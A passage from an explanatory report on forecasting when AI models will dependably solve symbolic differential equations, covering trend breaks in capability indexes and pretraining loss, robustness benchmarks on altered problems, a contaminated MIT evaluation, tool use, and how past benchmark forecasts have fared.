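Epoch AI's April report tested whether this was a real break. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They scored each curve on how well it predicted later results, mainly over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of the four measures of ability. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. But some of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and the gap between their forecasts and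 those of a straight line grows over time.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions, though there was also only a year of earlier WeirdML data. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The same is true of differential equations, so forecasts for them should probably use the faster pace.

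The estimated size and date of the break depend on the method. The Epoch AI analysis cited earlier found a speed-up of about 90% and dated the break to April 2024. That method looks for a single breakpoint, but Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

The trend line for the leading models may also combine different companies' trends. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that only OpenAI sped up in 2024, that Anthropic did so in late 2025, and that each roughly doubled its pace once. If so, the overall trend can steepen when a faster-moving company takes the lead, even if no company has accelerated twice. The newest record fits that account, though it fits others too. Epoch AI's September trend line projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),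 in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, but they warn that this is "just one data point".

A much larger break has appeared in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki considers it the key to tracking progress. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

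The forecast depends heavily on which of those rates is used. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, gives a loss of about 0.76 for the OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results, and reports that the company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

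There are good reasons not to extend the steep line very far. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed gains then arrived together. Gains from clearing such a backlog come only once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but can't rule out, partly because the test text was small.

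Even if the break is real, it need not carry over to test scores. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to working on research problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers see no matching break in the capability indexes in 2026. They suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

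Solving differential equations depends heavily on later training, which the loss doesn't measure. So the loss data are a reason to give more probability to early dates, but it would be a mistake to multiply the rate in the logit example by seven, which would cut 19 months to under three.

Some apparent breaks in a trend may also come from the choice of scale. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. People usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve quickly up to 30 minutes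 and then slow down.

### When scores are still near zero

Extrapolation works worst on tasks that models can't yet do, which are the ones people most want to forecast. The logit of 0% is minus infinity, so there is no line to extend. If a model solves none of 100 problems, its true success rate could easily be 3% or 0.01%. At the rate in the earlier example, reaching 90% would take about four years from 3% and more than eight from 0.01%. A single lucky answer that raises the score from one in 100 to two would also count as six months of progress.

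One reply is to run more attempts. A hundred answers to each of 100 problems can distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, which a single run can't do. Another is to mark the steps as well as the final answer. Suppose that a solution takes five steps and a model must get all of them right:

| Success rate on each step | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
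| 98% | 90% |

Forecasters who saw only final answers would miss most of the progress behind that first 3%, but they could have followed it from the start by grading the steps, as long as they chose steps that limit the model. Choosing them is fairly easy for differential equations because the steps are familiar operations such as separating variables and integrating.

Forecasters can also note when tuned models start to score and use the finetuning law described earlier to estimate when an untuned model will. These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. A finer measure shows that models are improving, but not what level of it corresponds to a 90% score. Forecasters have to work out that link from other tasks or from stronger models. Pretraining loss is the finest measure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear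 at which level of loss.

Models stopped scoring near zero on textbook differential equations some time ago, but forecasters have only one measurement to work from. o1-mini scored 29.5% on the undergraduate test of late 2024, and nobody seems to have run the leading models of 2026 on the same problems. A trend forecaster therefore has to take the rate of improvement from the general index and assume that models have improved at differential equations about as fast as at everything else.

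## The case that a high score is not a dependable ability

Forecasts based on benchmark lifetimes, tuned results and trends all give a date when some model will score 90%. Sceptics expect the ability to become standard later, because people rely on a standard ability without checking the answers. If a model gets 90% of equations right and its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of solving all ten of a user's equations correctly (0.9^10).

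Sceptics also doubt that a 90% score carries over to the equations people need solved. Test problems often come from the same generator as the training problems, or from textbooks that the model has read. A model could do well on them by learning what they look like, then fail when a coefficient changes. Symbolic mathematics is well suited to testing for this weakness. The rule for integrating cos(kx) is the same for every nonzero k, so a model that applies it should get every version right, and a program can generate and mark thousands of versions.

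### Davis's review of the 2019 network

Davis (2019), a computer scientist at New York University, gave an early statement of this view in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, which appeared in the same month as the Lample and Charton paper it criticised. He called their network impressive but thought that the comparison with Mathematica heavily favoured the network.

The test set was one reason to doubt that a high score showed a dependable ability. Differentiating a formula usually makes it longer, so problems made by differentiating their solutions tend to be long and have short answers. Davis's example is sin(sin(sin(sin x))), whose derivative is a product of four cosines. The longest is cos(sin(sin(sin x))), and anyone who notices the pattern can get the integral by changing its outer cos to sin. Davis also wondered whether the network relied on the order of the factors,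 since the differentiation software probably always writes them in the same order, and nobody seemed to have tested this by shuffling them.

Mathematica also had a larger space to search. Many differential equations have solutions in *special functions*, which have standard names but can't be built from ordinary functions such as exp and sin. For example, Mathematica can solve x²y'' + xy' + (x² − 16)y = 0 using Bessel functions. The network had to search only ordinary functions, because they were enough to solve every equation in the test.

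The network never had to simplify a problem before solving it, either. Davis offers this integral as a trick question:

∫ [sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ))] dx

The integral of sin² + cos² is x + c, because sin² + cos² is always 1. Charton told Davis that the network could not have solved such problems, because it did no simplification at that stage. Davis thought this would be easy to fix by adding a simplifier or by training the network on deliberately complicated versions of simple formulas.

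Davis's most serious point for anyone hoping to rely on the network is that it always gives an answer. Changing a long integrand slightly almost certainly leaves an integral with no formula in ordinary functions. Mathematica would give up or run out of time, but the network would still print a formula, necessarily a wrong one. Davis therefore expected the network to get nearly all random, very long integrals wrong. A user could catch the errors only by checking each answer, which is hard with expressions this long.

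Lample and Charton's own paper supports Davis's worry about the test set. They generated integrals in several ways. The forward method asks SymPy to integrate a random function and keeps the result if it succeeds, and the backward method differentiates a random function. A further method builds new examples from known ones using integration by parts. These are the scores with one answer per problem:

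| Training data | Forward test set | Backward test set |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 93.6% | 10.9% |
| Backward | 18.9% | 98.4% |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6% | 98.2% |
| All three | 89.1% | 98.1% |

The network trained on backward examples scored 98.4% on problems of the same kind but failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. On the forward test set it scored 18.9%, which rose to only 27.5% when it was allowed 50 answers per problem. Answers were usually shorter than the problems in its training data but longer in the forward test set.

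But the last row shows that a broader training set removed most of the weakness while barely lowering the backward score. The forward-trained network also solved some integrals that SymPy couldn't, even though SymPy could solve every example in its training set. So it had learned something more general than a list of SymPy's answers.

### Changing one number

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) gave much simpler integrals to the version trained on all three kinds of data. They chose random whole-number coefficients up to 100, a range they say the training data covered. They also tested the network on problems it had already solved, with slight changes.

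| Problem | One answer: share wrong | 50 answers: share with none right |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ log(k₂x) | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 0% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 15.4% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| A solved problem multiplied by k | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| A solved problem plus eˣ | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The network failed on some integrals that need only the rules a calculus student learns in the first few weeks. It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴² instead of (88/43)x⁴³. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. For the constant −136, it gave a long expression that simplifies to −128x instead of −136x.

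Most of the failures involve division. The network had learned to divide by 2, which is all that k₁x requires, but it hadn't reliably learned to divide by 43. Neural networks of that period were generally poor at arithmetic, so the results may reflect weak arithmetic more than a failure to understand integration, though the user gets a wrong answer either way.

These results are dated because they concern one small network trained only on formulas, but they still show how far a test score can mislead. The network had found a correct answer among its top ten for at least 95% of the problems in each of its three original test sets.

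### General models on altered problems

To find out whether general models have the same weakness, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, collected 100 seed problems. There are 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 problems on series, 15 on limits and 10 on hypergeometric functions, a family of special functions. Counting the seeds, the benchmark has 35,368 problems, because a program generated hundreds of variants of each seed:

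- *Symbolic* variants add letters that stand for constants. For example, the integral of x²eˣ becomes the integral of x²e^(Fx). The method stays the same apart from one substitution.
- *Numeric* variants put numbers, some as long as ten digits, in place of the letters.
- *Equivalence* variants insert expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). They are much like the trick question in Davis's review, and they make up 55% of the benchmark.

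Each model got one attempt per problem. A program compared the model's formula with the answer key, algebraically and by substituting random numbers, and accepted the answer if either check succeeded. The table shows how eight of the models did without running code.

| Model | Seeds | All problems | Differential equations, with variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
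| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.3% | 73.7% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 48.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 11.8% | 10.7% |

This is strong evidence for the sceptics' view. Three models scored above 90% on the seeds, but none came close to that on the variants. A forecaster using only the seeds would have dated first general success to early 2025, when these models still got about a fifth of slightly altered problems wrong.

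Shalyt and colleagues justify the many equivalence variants by noting that expressions like sin² + cos² turn up in the middle of long derivations, even though few people would write that where they mean 1. Leaving these variants out would help the weak models more than the strong ones. GPT-4o's overall score would rise from 17% to about 26%, while o4-mini's would stay at about 77%. o4-mini did worst on the symbolic variants, which a physicist would find most natural, scoring 71.8%.

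The benchmark is also less precise than its large number of problems suggests, because all the variants come from 100 seeds. According to its own statistical analysis, the variants are equivalent to roughly 1,440 independent questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way.

The top three models kept about 83% of their seed scores on the full benchmark, while the next best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept 63%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that this could be a "regime shift", with the newest models robust in a way that older ones were not. All three are reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 33 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, so training to reason at length evidently helped a lot.

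But the jump in robustness mostly disappears on the logit scale described earlier. The drop from the seeds to the full benchmark is 1.7 logits for o4-mini, 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.2 for GPT-4o. So the variants are harder by a similar amount for every model, and the strong models lose fewer percentage points because their seed scores are much higher. With only 100 seeds, each drop is uncertain by nearly half a logit, so a modest change in robustness is still possible.

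If the drop on altered problems is roughly constant, models will still develop a dependable ability, but later than their full scores suggest. o4-mini came out about 11 months after GPT-4o, and its full score was 2.9 logits higher. At that pace, models would make up a drop of 1.5 logits in about six months. That gain includes the one-time effect of the arrival of reasoning models, so a year or more is also plausible.

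Memorised answers don't seem to explain much of the result, because seeing the original problem and its answer helped little on the harder symbolic and numeric variants. When Shalyt and colleagues included both in the prompt for three of the models, scores on those variants rose by only 2 to 7 points, compared with 2, 27 and 43.5 points on the easiest ones.

Differential equations were about average in difficulty for this benchmark. The models averaged 45.6% on them and 46.8% overall, doing best on limits (59.5%) and worst on integrals (42.6%). This is some evidence that the poor results on the 2024 undergraduate benchmark came more from its syllabus and marking than from a particular weakness in differential equations. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so leading models would almost certainly score much higher now.

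### Davis's forecast in hindsight

Davis ended his 2019 review by saying he saw "no reason whatever" to suppose that neural systems would replace symbolic software in the foreseeable future. On the 2025 variants, the leading general models scored about twice as high as SymPy, which solved 39.2% of all the problems and 21.9% of the equivalence variants. SymPy cannot simplify two of the harder expressions that equal 1.

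SymPy scored 100% on the seeds, but this is an artefact of how they were chosen. Shalyt and colleagues validated the seeds with computer algebra systems, so problems that the software couldn't handle were unlikely to be included. A fair comparison would need seeds chosen without the software's help.

SymPy is also much weaker than Maple and Mathematica on differential equations, as noted earlier, and Shalyt and colleagues give no overall score for either. They do report some failures, including an altered limit for which WolframAlpha gave a false answer instead of giving up, so this fault isn't limited to neural networks.

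If "supersede" means that people stop using symbolic software, Davis has been right so far. The benchmark's own marking program is built on SymPy. But general models have improved far more than his wording suggests. His criticisms of the 2019 network have held up much better than his forecast, probably because they concerned one design and its training data. General models approach the same problems differently, so his criticism of the older network's training told him little about them.

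### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

A score can also be wrong from the start. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, with prompt engineering, got a perfect score on a set of university questions that excluded those with images. GPT-4 also graded the answers. The questions came from a collection of 4,550, taken from problem sets and exams in every course that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science.

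Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, were sceptical of the paper's methods. Their response, *What follows is a critical analysis*, explains that much of the test data was contaminated in a way that gave the model the answers. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a newspaper report, says that the worked examples in the prompts were too similar to the answers. Analytics India Magazine reports that the students also found incomplete questions, so a perfect score suggests a problem with the test.

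The students then ran the questions again without worked examples. Of the first 96 answers that they and volunteer experts marked, about 58% were right, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. One of the paper's authors withdrew it nine days after its release. The stated reason was that the team lacked permission to release the data.

*Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (Davis, 2022) had raised a similar suspicion about the Codex system described earlier, which came from some of the same researchers. The system got 71% of the questions right without examples. It then retried the ones it had failed, this time with worked examples, which raised the score to 81%. Davis asked how the system detected that a first attempt had failed. If it checked the answer key, the extra ten points don't count.

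Anyone who believed the perfect score would have concluded that a general model had mastered university mathematics, including differential equations, by mid-2023. More than a year later, the best model on the undergraduate benchmark still failed most of the differential equations problems. Marking errors can also lower scores, as the faulty FrontierMath key did, so a forecaster shouldn't just subtract a few points from every published result. But an extraordinary score that depends on a model marking its own work deserves much less weight than an ordinary score from a reliable checker.

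### Consistency in the models of 2026

Kelly and colleagues provide the best current evidence on whether leading models are reliable. The top five scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the strict test described earlier, which requires sixteen right answers to a family of similar questions. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass this test only 85% of the time.

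Most of the wrong answers involved images, but the results for symbols and numbers are more relevant to differential equations. The 40 task families in this group include arithmetic, sorting and following rules exactly.

| Model | Families with all sixteen answers right, symbols and numbers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 70.3% |
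| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (small) | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 30.0% |

Solving a differential equation by hand takes many steps about as difficult as these tasks, though none of the tasks is itself a differential equation. The best models now seem dependable enough to make the sceptics' objection much weaker. The objection is still strong for cheap models, which determine when an ability becomes standard. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, and 111 of them involved small models. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer.

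Reliability also depends on how long a model reasons. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of these families at its high reasoning setting and 55.1% at its low one. A benchmark score from the high setting would be a poor guide for someone who uses the low one to save time or money.

The top twelve models' failures don't look like missing knowledge. Getting one question in a family wrong only weakly predicted getting the others wrong, and most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In 2024, by contrast, o1-mini tended to fail on every version of the same differential equation.

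Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. People make mistakes too, and without calculators they got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had removed the ones that people found hard. At that rate, a person would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time if the errors were independent.

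### Whether a model with a tool has the ability

A model that can run code should avoid many slips, because a computer algebra system does arithmetic reliably. Sceptics answer that the software then has the ability and the model merely operates it. Davis made this argument about the Codex system, which translated a question in English into a call to SymPy and let that software do the mathematics. He thought the translation itself was remarkable. Without the software, GPT-3 had solved only 18% of the same questions, or 31% with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

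Two of the examples show what can go wrong when only the final answer counts. One question asked for a derivative from the definition, which means working out a limit, but the program called SymPy's differentiation command instead. Another asked whether a series converges. The program ran a command that did not determine this, did not use its output, and printed that the series converges, which happened to be true.

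But using a tool well can itself take mathematical judgement, as *SciML Agents* shows for numerical solvers. Some equations are *stiff*, which roughly means that a simple solver becomes unstable on them unless it takes tiny steps. Large coefficients are often a warning sign. The researchers therefore wrote equations whose large coefficients cancel, in the style of this invented one:

y' = (1,000 sin² t + 1,000 cos² t − 1,001)y

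The bracket equals −1, so the equation is y' = −y and a simple solver is the right choice. On equations disguised with trigonometry, GPT-4.1 chose the right solver 21.7% of the time with a plain prompt and every time with a prompt that told it to simplify first. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, chose correctly every time with either prompt when it reasoned step by step. So by 2025 a small general model could do the simplification that Davis found missing in 2019, at least in this easy form.

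Those who would count tool use reply that people care about the whole system, and that an engineer who uses Mathematica can still solve differential equations. A system can also check its answers by substituting them into the equation, which makes it more dependable than a single-attempt score suggests. If a model is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent and the checker never makes a mistake, at least one of three attempts will be right 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). When no formula exists, the checker can reject every attempt and the system can report that it found no solution, which answers Davis's most serious criticism.

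Real errors aren't independent, however. In Kelly and colleagues' data, about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and trying again doesn't help with those. Checking by substitution also misses omitted solutions and can't detect that the model set up the wrong equation from a word problem.

Shalyt and colleagues measured how much difference code makes by running five models with and without it.

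| Model | Seeds, no code | Seeds, code | All problems, no code | All problems, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 91% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 92% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 87% | 78.5% | 69.5% |

The two strongest models did worse with code. On the full set, o4-mini's score fell by 2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9, perhaps because the prompt told the models to use Python and SymPy can't solve the hardest variants directly. A better way of combining a model with symbolic software can help. Neither GPT-4o nor the symbolic software could solve one difficult integral alone, but Mathematica solved it after GPT-4o simplified it with a substitution.

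For leading models, counting results obtained with tools probably changes the date less than it once did. It still matters for cheap models, if they gain from code as GPT-4o did. But even with code, GPT-4o solved barely a third of the full set, so access to a tool was not enough to make it dependable.

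## How forecasts of AI benchmark scores have turned out

Davis doubted that neural networks would replace symbolic software, but he gave no probability or date. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts precise enough to score. Their record can help show whether forecasters tend to underestimate progress, a point on which the approaches described so far differ. If they do, anyone estimating when an ability will become standard should move the whole forecast earlier. If they err about equally in both directions, the forecast only needs to cover a wider range of dates.

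### What calibration means

An *80% interval* is a range that a forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many questions, about 80% of these intervals contain the result. Even a calibrated forecaster misses about one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

A finer test uses the whole forecast distribution. If a forecaster gave a 41% chance to a score of 69.6% or lower, and the score was 69.6%, the result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 100, the forecasts were centred too low, and if they cluster at both ends, the intervals were too narrow.

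Forecasting contests use scoring rules that reward calibration and also reward narrow forecasts when they are right. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong.

### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

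| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU result was also far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The image and video results were both within the range that forecasters had considered plausible, with video above the central forecast and images below it. The image test, which used altered images, was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast. It was also the only one designed to measure robustness, so sceptics about high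 scores might have predicted the slower progress.

The longer-range forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best model of June 2022 had almost reached the score forecast for 2025. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score by the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

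The 2022 forecast was too low only because Google released the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier. The timing doesn't explain the error in the June 2023 forecast, which was less than half of what Minerva had already scored.

A better excuse is that Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval because of this limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score using software without such a limit. The June 2022 score was already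 at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

### The second year

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, then made his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. For MATH, they considered the question from several angles:

- Extending the past rate of improvement gave 85%.
- Cutting that rate to 60%, because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, gave 71%.
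- Adding up improvements that seemed within reach, such as a better way of choosing among a model's many answers, also gave 71%.
- There was a 12% chance that nobody would publish any significant progress.

Steinhardt combined these by judgement, then moved the result up slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median forecast | 64.1% | 72.5% |
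| Steinhardt's median forecast | 73% | 82% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Percentile of Steinhardt's forecast | 41st | 66th |

Both results were near the centre of his forecasts, one above and one below. A calibrated forecaster would expect this, but two results can't establish calibration. His intervals were also very wide, with an 80% interval for MATH of 55% to 90% on a forecast less than a year ahead.

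Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same surprise the year before, and their range for MATH included the result. But the MMLU score was again far above their range. Steinhardt had said at the time that their median looked too low. One existing model was much better than the record-holder at the science and mathematics questions, and a combination of the two would already have scored about 74%.

The rules also affected the result, because they didn't allow models to use a calculator or run code on MATH. A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% that August, which would have been at about the 80th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast.

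### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise began in the summer of 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores predictions that 169 people made between June and October of that year. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records at predicting events of many kinds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

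| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Experts may have done better partly because they followed the news. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts a lot in the final round.

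Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. These results only slightly favour the forecasters who extrapolate trends, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and simple formulas do well on those.

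The participants' low forecasts for AI didn't come from a habit of expecting little from every new technology, since they overestimated progress on two others. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

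### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of the year. There were 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers who expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
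|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |

The forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on the other two. On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result. This is limited evidence that the intervals were good, because fewer than two in five respondents gave one and all of them were predicting the same five numbers. If one score had come out very differently, most of the intervals for that benchmark would have missed it. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score up from 66.3% after publication, and the share in the table may reflect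 the older figure.

The combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

Respondents' reasons help explain the other misses. Some who underestimated Cybench scores said the benchmark looked hard, and they didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Respondents had sensible reasons to expect a high score, since companies were competing for the top spot and benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores start to climb.

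People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores, but overall they were no more accurate than the rest. The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the true figure, so respondents were overconfident about revenue.

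### The record for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss, came third in that survey. In January 2026 she made predictions about five kinds of task. For each kind, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked these predictions in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

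| Area | Easier task (80%) | August | Harder task (20%) | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
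| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra's probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. On a generous count, four were done by mid-August, compared with about three at a steady pace. Cotra estimates that AI reached the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was clearly ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Symbolic differential equations are also easy to specify, and they belong to mathematics, where AI outpaced her forecasts the most.

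She also predicted a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a difference of about four months' progress at the recent pace. A year earlier, though, she had slightly overestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue.

Some forecasts missed by far more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts he made in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

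Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were so far off. He wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the logit scale used earlier, those two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate.

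He predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about six hours, and in October that forecast seemed on track. By his count, three results were within his intervals, and the other two were much higher than he expected.

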